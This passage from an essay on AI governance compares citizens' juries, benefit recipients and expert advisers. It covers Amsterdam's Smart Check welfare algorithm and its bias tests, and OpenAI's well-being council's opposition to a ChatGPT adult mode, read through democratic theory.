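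Thirteen of the 36 said it was at least fairly important for an individual to get an explanation of a kidney decision, yet 33 chose the system that gave none. A survey that asked only whether explanations were important would not have shown how readily people would give them up for accuracy.

The votes depend on a trade-off between accuracy and explanation that the organisers built into the scenarios. They set each system's accuracy to make the choices clear and did not claim that real systems perform this way. Some researchers dispute that the two generally conflict, and van der Veer and colleagues accept that a simple model can sometimes do as well as a complex one. A hospital with such a model could have both accuracy and explanation, and the jurors' votes do not suggest that they would object.

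The choice of witnesses may also have affected the jurors' votes. For the medical scenarios, jurors heard from people close to the patients' point of view, including someone waiting for a kidney. For recruitment and criminal justice, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff. Hearing from a rejected applicant or a former prisoner might have changed some votes.

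Even with the same witnesses and materials, the two juries disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's jurors split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the one with a partial explanation. A single jury of this size is an unreliable guide to what the country would decide. The medical votes are more convincing because both juries agreed by large majorities.

van der Veer and colleagues suggest that the public may value explanations in medicine less than professionals often assume. Doctors do misjudge what patients want in other settings, but no group of professionals voted in this study. The comparison relies partly on a separate survey of 170 physicians, 88% of whom preferred AI that could explain itself. Nobody had asked them to give up any accuracy for it. Physicians also have to answer for a decision and discuss it with the patient, so they may need an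 explanation even when the patient does not. Given the jurors' three options, they might have voted the same way.

### Juries with more open questions

An Australian jury had more freedom. It was asked under which circumstances, if any, health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) report in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care* that the jury's 30 members deliberated for 18 days in 2023, mostly online but with three days together in Sydney.

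The jurors made 15 recommendations rather than voting on a list of systems. They wanted a national charter for AI in health care and an independent body to manage it. They said that an AI system should perform at least as well as current practice, that its makers should disclose its training data and flaws, and that patients should be able to refuse it. Each recommendation needed the support of 24 jurors, and 13 of the 15 were unanimous.

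The Australians asked for both accuracy and openness, whereas the British jurors had to give up some of one to get more of the other. The two results are compatible, since disclosing a system's general weaknesses is different from explaining what it decided about one patient. But a regulator who read only the British votes might conclude that patients care little about transparency. Bigman and Gray's objection to the Moral Machine also applies here. A forced choice shows which of two things people value more, but not whether they would rather avoid the choice.

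Open questions have the opposite weakness, because people can easily agree that AI should be fair and accurate when they don't have to give anything up for it. The Australian recommendations would give a hospital little help in choosing between an accurate system and an explainable one. The jurors were also unusually willing to take part. The organisers invited 6,000 households, and only 109 eligible people responded. The organisers selected jurors to resemble the country in age, education and other characteristics, but this could not remove other differences between the people who responded and those who didn't.

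Experts influence a jury even when they have no vote. In Australia, the four experts who gave the main evidence also co-wrote the study, although each had the other three review their presentation. In Britain, an independent panel checked the materials for bias. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) examines this influence in a jury of about 20 Brussels residents, who considered how an imaginary AI system should ration electricity during a shortage.

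The residents decided which households and values should have priority, and set conditions for the system. But the organisers and researchers had already framed the problem as how to design AI to ration power. A resident who thought the city should spend the money on preventing shortages would have had trouble giving that as an answer. Pop Stefanija and Heyman conclude that the format gave a voice to people usually ignored in AI ethics, but narrowed the problem they could discuss and risked affirming the technology it was supposed to examine.

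### Facts, questions and values

Researchers compared how experts and the public judge risk long before either group had to judge AI. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised the classic findings in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Two groups of lay people, League of Women Voters members and college students, each rated nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of risk experts ranked it 20th.

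Slovic argued that much of the disagreement came from experts and lay people understanding the word "risk" differently, while the usual explanation at the time was that the public was ignorant. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths expected each year. Lay people could also estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked to, but when asked about "risk" they considered other things, such as whether an accident could kill many people at once or harm future generations.

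In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) later evaluated the nine studies that had compared experts with lay people and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones had not separated expertise from social and demographic differences that also affect how people judge risk. For instance, if the experts in a study are mostly men and the lay people mostly women, a gap between their judgements may have nothing to do with expertise.

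A review of nine flawed studies cannot show that experts know no more than anyone else. But in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) also found that experts and lay people were both quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood. Lay people's mistakes about common dangers probably explain less of their disagreement with experts than experts tend to assume. This may not hold for AI, since the public has had much less experience of it than of cars or disease.

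In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, AI experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit the United States. The gap may come partly from different beliefs about what AI will do and partly from different ideas of what counts as a benefit, such as national income or secure jobs. Rowe and Wright's warning also applies, because AI experts differ from the public in far more than their knowledge of AI. Their careers in the field are unlikely to explain the whole gap, however, because superforecasters, most of whom don't have careers in AI, were even more optimistic.

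Experts and the public can thus disagree because they hold different beliefs about the facts, are answering different questions, or have different values. The remedy depends on which of these is the cause.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What deliberation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about facts | Whether explanations help doctors to catch a system's errors | Remove much of it, where good evidence exists |
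| The question answered | Physicians asked whether they like explanations, jurors asked what they would give up for them | Expose it, so that both groups can answer the same question |
| Values | Whether a child's life should come before an older person's | Clarify it and perhaps narrow it, but often not remove it |

Deliberation works best on facts, because everyone hears the same evidence and can question the witnesses. It is less useful when the witnesses don't know the answer either, as with AI's effects over 20 years. It can also lead everyone to make the same mistake. All 36 British jurors voted on the assumption that a more accurate system would explain less, and more discussion would not have corrected this unless a witness had challenged it.

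Differences in the question each group was asked are easier to fix. Researchers could show physicians the three systems that the jurors saw and ask them to vote, without holding five days of hearings. If the physicians chose the accurate system for strokes, the apparent disagreement would disappear. If they still chose the explainable one, researchers could ask whether they expected explanations to prevent mistakes (which evidence could test) or thought that patients had a right to explanations even if the system was less accurate.

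The remaining disagreement is mostly about values. The British jurors heard the same evidence about criminal justice and voted on the same question, yet they split 15, 13 and 8. Some may have read the evidence differently, since several doubted that AI could predict reoffending at all. But they also disagreed about how to weigh an offender's chance to understand and respond to a decision against public safety. People may hear the full case for a system and still reject it, as benefit recipients in Amsterdam did with the city's welfare algorithm. Experts also disagree about values, and the German commission's 14 members ended their discussions without a consensus on when the number of people at risk should count.

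Someone then has to decide, and neither expertise nor a survey gives them the right to. Suppose a well-run jury of Germans heard every argument about age and still wanted cars to spare children first. The commission could no longer blame the disagreement on ignorance or a badly worded question, but it could reply that a majority may not vote away an older person's equal protection. A member of the commission made this argument when the Moral Machine results came out, telling the Science Media Center in *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen* that the German constitution rules out discriminatory laws. If that is right, the ban on choosing by age gets its authority from the constitution, and would keep it even if the commission had been wrong about what the public wants.

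## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm and the benefit recipients who opposed it

The city of Amsterdam wanted to use an algorithm called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that might contain mistakes or fraud. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates heard the city's case for the algorithm and asked the city to stop. Expert reviewers approved the project, and the city continued. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, gives the fullest account.

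When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or make an unannounced home visit, and the investigation may delay payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. Mistakes can hurt applicants too, because anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

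The city had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

Amsterdam therefore chose a type of model that lets people see how each characteristic affects the score. The final version used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, an employee would check each flagged case before a full investigation began, and people would make the final decision on every application.

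### Four ways to measure fairness

Leaving out nationality does not guarantee equal treatment, because other characteristics may be more common in some groups. The city also trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the model could have learned the biases of the caseworkers who chose whom to investigate. To check for this, the city had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical audit, compares four definitions of fairness using results from the first version of the model.

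| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last, on which Dutch applicants did worse. The city chose to equalise the number of wrongly flagged applicants as a share of all applicants in each group. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that this burden should fall evenly across the groups. It thought the last measure focused too narrowly on efficiency.

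This was a reasonable choice, but it would not have treated honest applicants equally. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 12% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's definition, but it would have flagged about 23% (12/53) of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 30% (12/40) of the non-Dutch ones.

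A statistician can prove that no model that makes such mistakes can equalise both measures when the groups differ in this way, but the proof does not show which measure matters more. Even the 53% and 40% depend on investigators' judgement of which cases had needed investigating, which the city admitted was partly subjective.

### The council's advice to stop

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and each approved the project. The city also consulted the Participation Council, which had up to 15 members and advised on welfare policy. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van de Verordening op de Participatieraad* (2015), the ordinance that set up the council, reserved at least a third of the seats for benefit recipients and most of the rest for organisations that represented them.

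City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the council thought that using variables such as year of birth to predict fraud was discriminatory, that the city would process too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

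The city removed age and some other variables but continued with Smart Check. It also seems to have understood proportionality differently from the council. In the register, the city called Smart Check proportionate because it would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. The council called it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Both sides could be right. Caseworkers flagged roughly 7% of people, and more than half of investigations found nothing, so perhaps 40 in every 1,000 applicants faced a needless investigation. If Smart Check had halved that number, it would have spared 20 people, but it would also have given a risk score to about 970 people who had committed no fraud. The city could reply that caseworkers already read all 1,000 applications and that it already held the data. But accuracy tests cannot determine how many needless investigations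 the city would have to prevent to justify scoring everyone.

Recipients also knew things about investigations that technical reviewers could not learn from the model. A reviewer can count wrongful flags, but someone who has waited for money while an official looked through her bank statements knows more about how much harm each one does. Henk Kroon, who helps recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct, which can happen even if the model passes a bias test.

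Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, and other advocates thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They were more worried about benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the requirement that recipients document every change in their circumstances, and the city's distrust of recipients. The council knew much more than the reviewers about what recipients needed, though it lacked the expertise to calculate the model's error rates.

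### How the city corrected the bias and it came back

The city ran its first bias test in May 2022. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

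The team tried to correct the model's bias against non-Western applicants by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others. As an invented example, suppose the data cover 100 people with a Western nationality and 100 with a non-Western one, and that investigators found problems in 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones.

| Past cases | Number | Weight of each | Weighted total |
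|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, no problem | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Each weight is 50 (the number of cases there would have been if problems were equally common in both groups) divided by the actual number of cases. With these weights, the model can no longer learn that problems are more common among non-Western applicants. If those applicants more often had several addresses on file, for example, the model would be less likely to treat this as a sign of risk.

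Reweighting makes sense if the original difference came from biased caseworkers. If the difference was real, reweighting gives up some accuracy to spread the burden more evenly. The old investigations could not show which was the case, because they mostly covered people someone had chosen to investigate.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But Lighthouse Reports found that it had become less fair to full-time parents, and the city had not tried to correct the bias against men. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city decided to try it on real applications.

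In 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people for investigation than the city had intended, and was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying who should be investigated.

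The extra investigations are easier to explain than the reversal. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, so the model's threshold for flagging people was probably too low. Raising it would have led to fewer investigations but might not have removed the bias.

Some of the reversal may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for instance, the rate for women would have been 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time in an unbiased system. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's own evaluation was inconclusive about discrimination but reported that the model seemed to work better than the old method and made fewer false accusations. However, Lighthouse Reports notes that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot,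 so the city could not compare the two directly.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What the pilot settled

Van der Vliet was not surprised by the result, because the risk of discrimination was one of the council's reasons for opposing the pilot. But the pilot supports only part of the council's case.

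| The council's objection | What the pilot adds |
|---|---|
| The algorithm could discriminate | Some support, since the bias returned after the city had corrected it |
| It used too much personal data for too little benefit | Some support, since the benefit was small or uncertain |
| The city lacked transparency and democratic control | Nothing |

Even on discrimination, the pilot supports the council's warnings less than it appears to. The council specifically complained about age, which the city removed from the algorithm. A general warning that an algorithm will treat some group unfairly is likely to come true if investigators compare enough groups.

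A bias test can give a city a reason to reject a system, but passing the test does not show that the city should use the system. If Amsterdam's pilot had gone perfectly, the council would have been wrong about bias but could still have objected to giving every applicant a risk score. If the city had removed the bias after the pilot failed, it would still have had to answer the council's other objections.

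Some experts agreed with the council. Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences and former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had advised the city informally for nearly two years. He thought Smart Check had problems that could not be fixed, and he warned in a letter that reweighting by nationality could hide unfairness within a group. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 10 of 100 migrants and 10 of 100 other people, the two groups would appear to be treated equally. But if 50 of the migrants were women and 8 of the 10 wrongly flagged migrants were women, the model would have wrongly flagged 16% of migrant women and 4% of migrant men.

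De Zwart objected more deeply to judging people by data about the past when nobody can predict their behaviour. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied. Experts who only checked Smart Check for bias would have had no reason to consider that alternative.

Other specialists took different positions. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that audits algorithms, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Amnesty International (2023) considers it almost impossible to develop such systems without bias or discrimination. A city could probably have found an expert to support or oppose such a system, whichever it wanted.

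### The case for continuing

The project team thought the city had given up too early. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, pointed out that ending the project was a decision to return to caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased. His argument is a strong reply to anyone who opposed Smart Check only because it was biased. In the pilot, the model was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers had been.

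Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system discriminated and said the council had always thought so. In a 2024 letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink similarly admitted that the city could not prevent bias among staff because everyone has it. If people and algorithms are both bound to be biased, that alone is no reason to prefer either.

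An algorithm's bias is often easier to measure and adjust than a caseworker's, which supports de Koning's plan for more testing. But a single model applies the same mistake to everyone, whereas caseworkers may make different mistakes. The pilot also gave the city little evidence that Smart Check's other benefits were worth the risk.

The city planned to learn more about human bias. Groot Wassink's letter describes a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks can show how common mistakes are in each group, which the old investigations could not. But Pulitzer Center reported in 2025 that the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

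De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group and members feared another scandal. He may have been right that no version would have satisfied them, but that could also be because they objected to the project itself rather than to its design.

### Whether outsiders know what claimants want

City staff might still have hoped to work out what most recipients would accept without relying on the council. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, tested how well people who do not claim benefits can do this, in three studies with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain. The imaginary AI systems in these studies decided claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more people, whereas Smart Check only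 chose whom to investigate.

In two of the studies, participants rated many combinations of speed and error on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, and others as they thought members of the other group would.

| Result | US study | UK study |
|---|---|---|
| How much lower claimants rated the AI than non-claimants did | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
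| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' ratings | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| How far claimants underestimated non-claimants' ratings | 4.8 points | 0.9 points |

These figures suggest that non-claimants were mostly describing their own views. In the US study, they predicted that claimants' ratings would be about half a point higher than their own group's, when claimants' ratings were actually 5.9 points lower. In the UK study, they predicted a difference in the right direction, but only about a quarter of its actual size.

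The researchers paid British participants 3p for each prediction within five points of the other group's average, up to a total of 60p. A larger reward might have improved their accuracy. Non-claimants were not clearly more accurate if they knew a claimant, had claimed other benefits or expected to claim in the future. Claimants' predictions about non-claimants were close in Britain but not in the United States, so the evidence that claimants understand the other group better is mixed.

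In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants cared roughly half as much about speed as non-claimants did, and slightly less about errors. Non-claimants overestimated how much both mattered to claimants. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have priorities that non-claimants do not recognise. If so, a developer could make a system faster and more accurate without giving claimants what they most want.

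The differences were small, and they do not show that most claimants would have rejected Smart Check. The Participation Council may have been more hostile to it than the average recipient. But the average result of a survey of the whole public can still hide such differences. In the US study, only about a fifth of participants were claimants, so the overall average was much closer to non-claimants' views. In the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), Dong warns policymakers against assuming that average opinion represents everyone involved.

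The non-claimants were ordinary members of the public, so the studies do not directly test how well experts predict claimants' views. A caseworker who talks to claimants every day might do better, or worse if she mainly meets people whose applications have gone wrong. But the results do weaken the assumption that goodwill, or knowing someone on benefits, is enough to know what claimants think. Doctors know their patients and still misjudge what they want. An expert who claims to speak for claimants should therefore compare some predictions with claimants' own answers, which a city could collect with a fairly cheap survey.

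The UK study also suggests that some resistance to AI has little to do with its performance. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, the average rating was 45.4, slightly in favour of the public servant. Telling participants that claimants could appeal to a person made no clear difference.

### When people can advise but not refuse

openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to Smart Check's development. It certainly changed the design. But the city acted on the advice that would improve the algorithm and set aside the advice to stop. The council had therefore helped to build a system it opposed, and the city could truthfully say that it had consulted recipients. Citizens' juries can face the same difficulty when organisers ask them how to use a technology but not whether to use it.

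Under the Participation Council's rules, the city executive had to consider the council's advice explicitly but did not have to follow it. One of the council's official purposes was to increase support for the way the city carried out welfare law, which is hard to reconcile with telling the city to abandon a project. The consultation also came about two years after design work had begun, when staff had more to lose by stopping.

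One can reasonably object to giving such a council a veto, because recipients did not elect its members and taxpayers also have an interest in how the city spends welfare money. But the elected city council did not make the decision to proceed either. Its members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote. They discussed Smart Check at length in 2024, after Groot Wassink had stopped it, and agreed with his decision.

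The city could have made refusal possible without a veto by having elected members vote before the pilot, with the Participation Council's objections in front of them. Technical reviewers could have explained how the model worked and how often it was wrong, and recipients could have described what an investigation was like and why they distrusted the plan. The members would then have had to decide whether the city should score applicants at all, which is a question of authority as well as knowledge.

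Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, citing an evaluation that had found the system was not working properly. Its explanation did not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A year later, the city adopted the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), which sets the rules for a replacement council. In it, the city promises members more practical support, including help with understanding policy and writing advice, and excludes everyone who served on the old council, to give others a turn. If the city proposed another Smart Check, the new council could advise against it, and the city would again have to consider that advice but could go ahead anyway.

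## OpenAI's well-being council and the right to decide for others

OpenAI set up a council of outside experts on well-being in October 2025, but announced no rule requiring the company to consider its advice. In January 2026, according to press reports, all eight members opposed a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and the company carried on with the plan. Unlike the expert reviewers in Amsterdam, who approved a system that the people affected did not want, the council opposed something that some of the people affected did want. The case is therefore a good test of whether knowing more gives anyone the right to decide for others.

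### How adult mode came and went

OpenAI says it wants to "treat adult users like adults". Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, explained this as extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. An adult who asked ChatGPT for flirtatious talk should get it. For teenagers, safety would come before freedom and privacy, and OpenAI would treat users as under 18 if it was unsure of their age.

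OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced the council on 14 October. Its members study subjects such as teenagers' social media use and the treatment of mental illness with digital tools. Some had already helped the company decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. OpenAI asked the council to advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. It also wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

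Hours later, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. He told critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on films, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). That August, he had said with pride that OpenAI had not given ChatGPT a "sex bot avatar", citing this as an example of growth the company had turned down.

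The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises a later Wall Street Journal report on the council's reaction. When OpenAI briefed the members in January, they argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", pointing to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

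The worry about minors was well founded. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as when they are active and how old the account is. According to the Journal, the system at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI told the newspaper its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. ChatGPT has around 100 million users under 18 each week, so a 12% error rate would misclassify up to 12 million of them, though many might never ask for erotica.

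OpenAI first planned to launch in December 2025, then in early 2026. At the start of March, it postponed the launch again, saying that other work mattered to more users but that it still believed in treating adults like adults. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the plan on hold indefinitely. Some employees doubted that an erotic chatbot fitted the company's mission of benefiting humanity, and some investors thought the small commercial gain did not justify the risk to its reputation. Engineers had also found that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. The council's opposition may have contributed, but it had not stopped the plan in January.

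OpenAI itself announced the council and the delay in early March, and confirmed the indefinite hold. It said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The unanimous opposition, the 12% figure and the objections from staff and investors come from the two newspapers, which relied largely on unnamed sources. The council's size is a little uncertain, since press reports give eight members and OpenAI's own page names six. Accounts of the age check also differ. The Next Web describes an error of about 10% across all users, not the share of minors mistaken for adults.

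Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. In August, OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18.

*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested the teen version and called it an "unacceptable risk". Clubic's *ChatGPT pour les ados* adds that accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version for days, even after testers told ChatGPT that the user was a teenager. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual role play. OpenAI disputes the findings and says the tests do not accurately reflect how its safeguards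 work in practice.

### Better answers and the people who know them

Someone who thinks the council should have had the last word might argue that there are better and worse answers to whether ChatGPT should offer erotica, that the council's members know those answers better than other people do, and that the council should therefore decide.

Some answers are surely better than others. If erotic chats left half their users unable to cope with human relationships, launching them would be a mistake, however popular they were. Even if erotica is a matter of taste, that suggests only that the best answer may differ from one adult to another.

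The claim that the council knows best is more doubtful. Its members know a great deal about how technology affects people's emotions and how teenagers develop, but nobody had much direct evidence about what months of erotic conversation with a chatbot do to an adult. OpenAI gave the lack of hard data as a reason for the hold, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). Suicides among users who had become attached to ChatGPT are reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't establish how often attachment does harm or whether erotica would make that harm more common.

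Some users know from experience what a relationship with a chatbot offers, which the council may not. In a 2025 survey of 1,012 American adults by Vantage Point Counseling Services, nearly one in three said they had had at least one intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. That share seems high, and people may have understood "intimate" in different ways, but even a far lower share would amount to millions of people. They may still be poor judges of how the relationship has affected them.

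The council's unanimous opposition is weaker evidence than it seems if people who study how technology harms mental health tend to expect harm. But OpenAI chose the council's members, and companies have little reason to choose advisers who will oppose them, so the council's opposition is stronger evidence than the same opposition from campaigners against pornography.

### Why knowing better is not enough

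Even if the council did know best, that might not give it the right to decide for others. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants, at least for the sake of argument, that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about them. He denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule, and calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a pharmacist knows better than a patient on warfarin whether she should take ibuprofen, but he has no right to take the packet from her.

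Expertise alone does not give someone the right to decide for others. Estlund argues that political power needs a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept, and that rule by a particular set of experts will not have one. People reasonably disagree about who the experts are. A religious parent and a sex therapist, for example, could both accept that some people are wise about erotica and still name entirely different people. People may also suspect that the experts, as a group, have unidentified biases.

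Estlund was writing about governments, which can punish people who disobey, whereas OpenAI cannot punish anyone for finding erotica elsewhere. His objection therefore defeats the claim that the council's knowledge entitles it to decide, but it does not show that adults have a right to the product.

OpenAI's own right to decide comes from the ordinary freedom of a business to choose what it sells, within the law, and not from superior knowledge. The company could give up some of that freedom, for instance by signing a contract not to launch without the council's consent, and the contract would then give the council a right to decide. Altman has said, correctly, that nobody elected OpenAI as the moral police, but the company also has no mandate from voters to decide how much risk other people's children should bear.

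Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, offers a way to use experts without putting them in charge. In *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012), he proposes that citizens choose society's aims and that experts, along with politicians and officials, work out the means. Citizens might decide that adults should be free to have erotic chats and that children must be kept out. Engineers and psychologists would then say which age checks work and which features encourage dependence.

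By this division of labour, the council was advising on means if its members meant that no available age check would keep minors out, because OpenAI had already accepted the aim of protecting minors. If they meant that adults should not form erotic attachments to software, they were rejecting one of the company's aims. The press accounts suggest they meant some of both. The council's expertise qualifies it much better to judge the age check than to judge how adults should live.

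Means and aims are not always easy to separate. Asking every adult for a passport helps keep children out, but it also reduces adults' privacy, which citizens may value for its own sake. Citizens also need a way to know that the experts are pursuing the aims they were given. Christiano's answer relies partly on people who understand enough of the subject to challenge the specialists, and on competition between experts with different views. In his account, expert opinion also limits which means citizens can reasonably choose. If every expert agreed that asking users for their date of birth would fail to keep out 15-year-olds, citizens could not reasonably choose it for that purpose. They could choose it only if they cared less about keeping 15-year-olds out.

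OpenAI chose the aims and the council commented on them. Neither appears to have consulted a representative group of citizens, whether adults, parents or teenagers.

Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), objects to arrangements that expect citizens to defer blindly, that is, to accept decisions they can neither scrutinise nor influence. A patient who trusts her doctor is not deferring blindly, because she can ask for reasons, get a second opinion or stop taking the pills. A ChatGPT user who heard only that eight experts were against erotica could do nothing comparable, since the reports cite no written opinion from the council. Accepting OpenAI's assurance that the age check was good enough would also be blind deference.

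Lafont also argues that such shortcuts tend not to produce the better outcomes expected of them, because people who have not been persuaded keep thinking and acting as before. An adult who wants erotic chats and sees no reason to avoid them can go to a smaller company or to Grok, a rival chatbot with looser rules. If the council is right about dependence, that person may become dependent on a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

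An obvious objection is that nobody has time to scrutinise everything. People take pills and cross bridges every day without reading the safety studies. Lafont can reply that even if most people never challenge a decision, their deference is not blind as long as journalists, rival experts and courts can challenge the regulators, and citizens can change the law.

### The best case for expert rule

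Jason Brennan, the best-known recent defender of rule by the knowledgeable, accepts Estlund's point that knowledge alone gives nobody a right to rule. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues instead from the incompetence of decision-makers. His example is a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts a man of murder. The man has a serious complaint even if the jurors were properly chosen and he happens to be guilty, because they should not have used such power so carelessly. Brennan infers that people have a right not to be subjected to high-stakes decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. He thinks many elections violate this right because most voters know little about what they are voting on.

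This argument is stronger than the one Estlund attacked because it only has to show that incompetent people have no right to impose serious risks on others, not that experts deserve to be in charge. Applied to OpenAI, it puts the burden on the company. If executives had exposed millions of teenagers to erotica without properly weighing what the engineers and the council had told them, those teenagers would have had the same kind of complaint as the defendant.

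But even if OpenAI is not competent to decide this question, the council would still need to show that it could judge the question well, and the missing research is as much a problem for the council as for OpenAI.

Somebody also has to define competence, and the people who pass a test of it may differ from everyone else in wealth, race or education. Brennan discusses a scheme that tries to correct for these differences. Everyone states their preferences and takes a quiz on basic facts, and statisticians estimate what the same population would want if everyone had scored well, holding characteristics such as income and race constant. A similar survey could estimate what better-informed adults would want from ChatGPT. It would work for facts that only some people know, such as how the age check operates, but not for facts that nobody knows yet. Whoever wrote the quiz would also decide which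 facts mattered.

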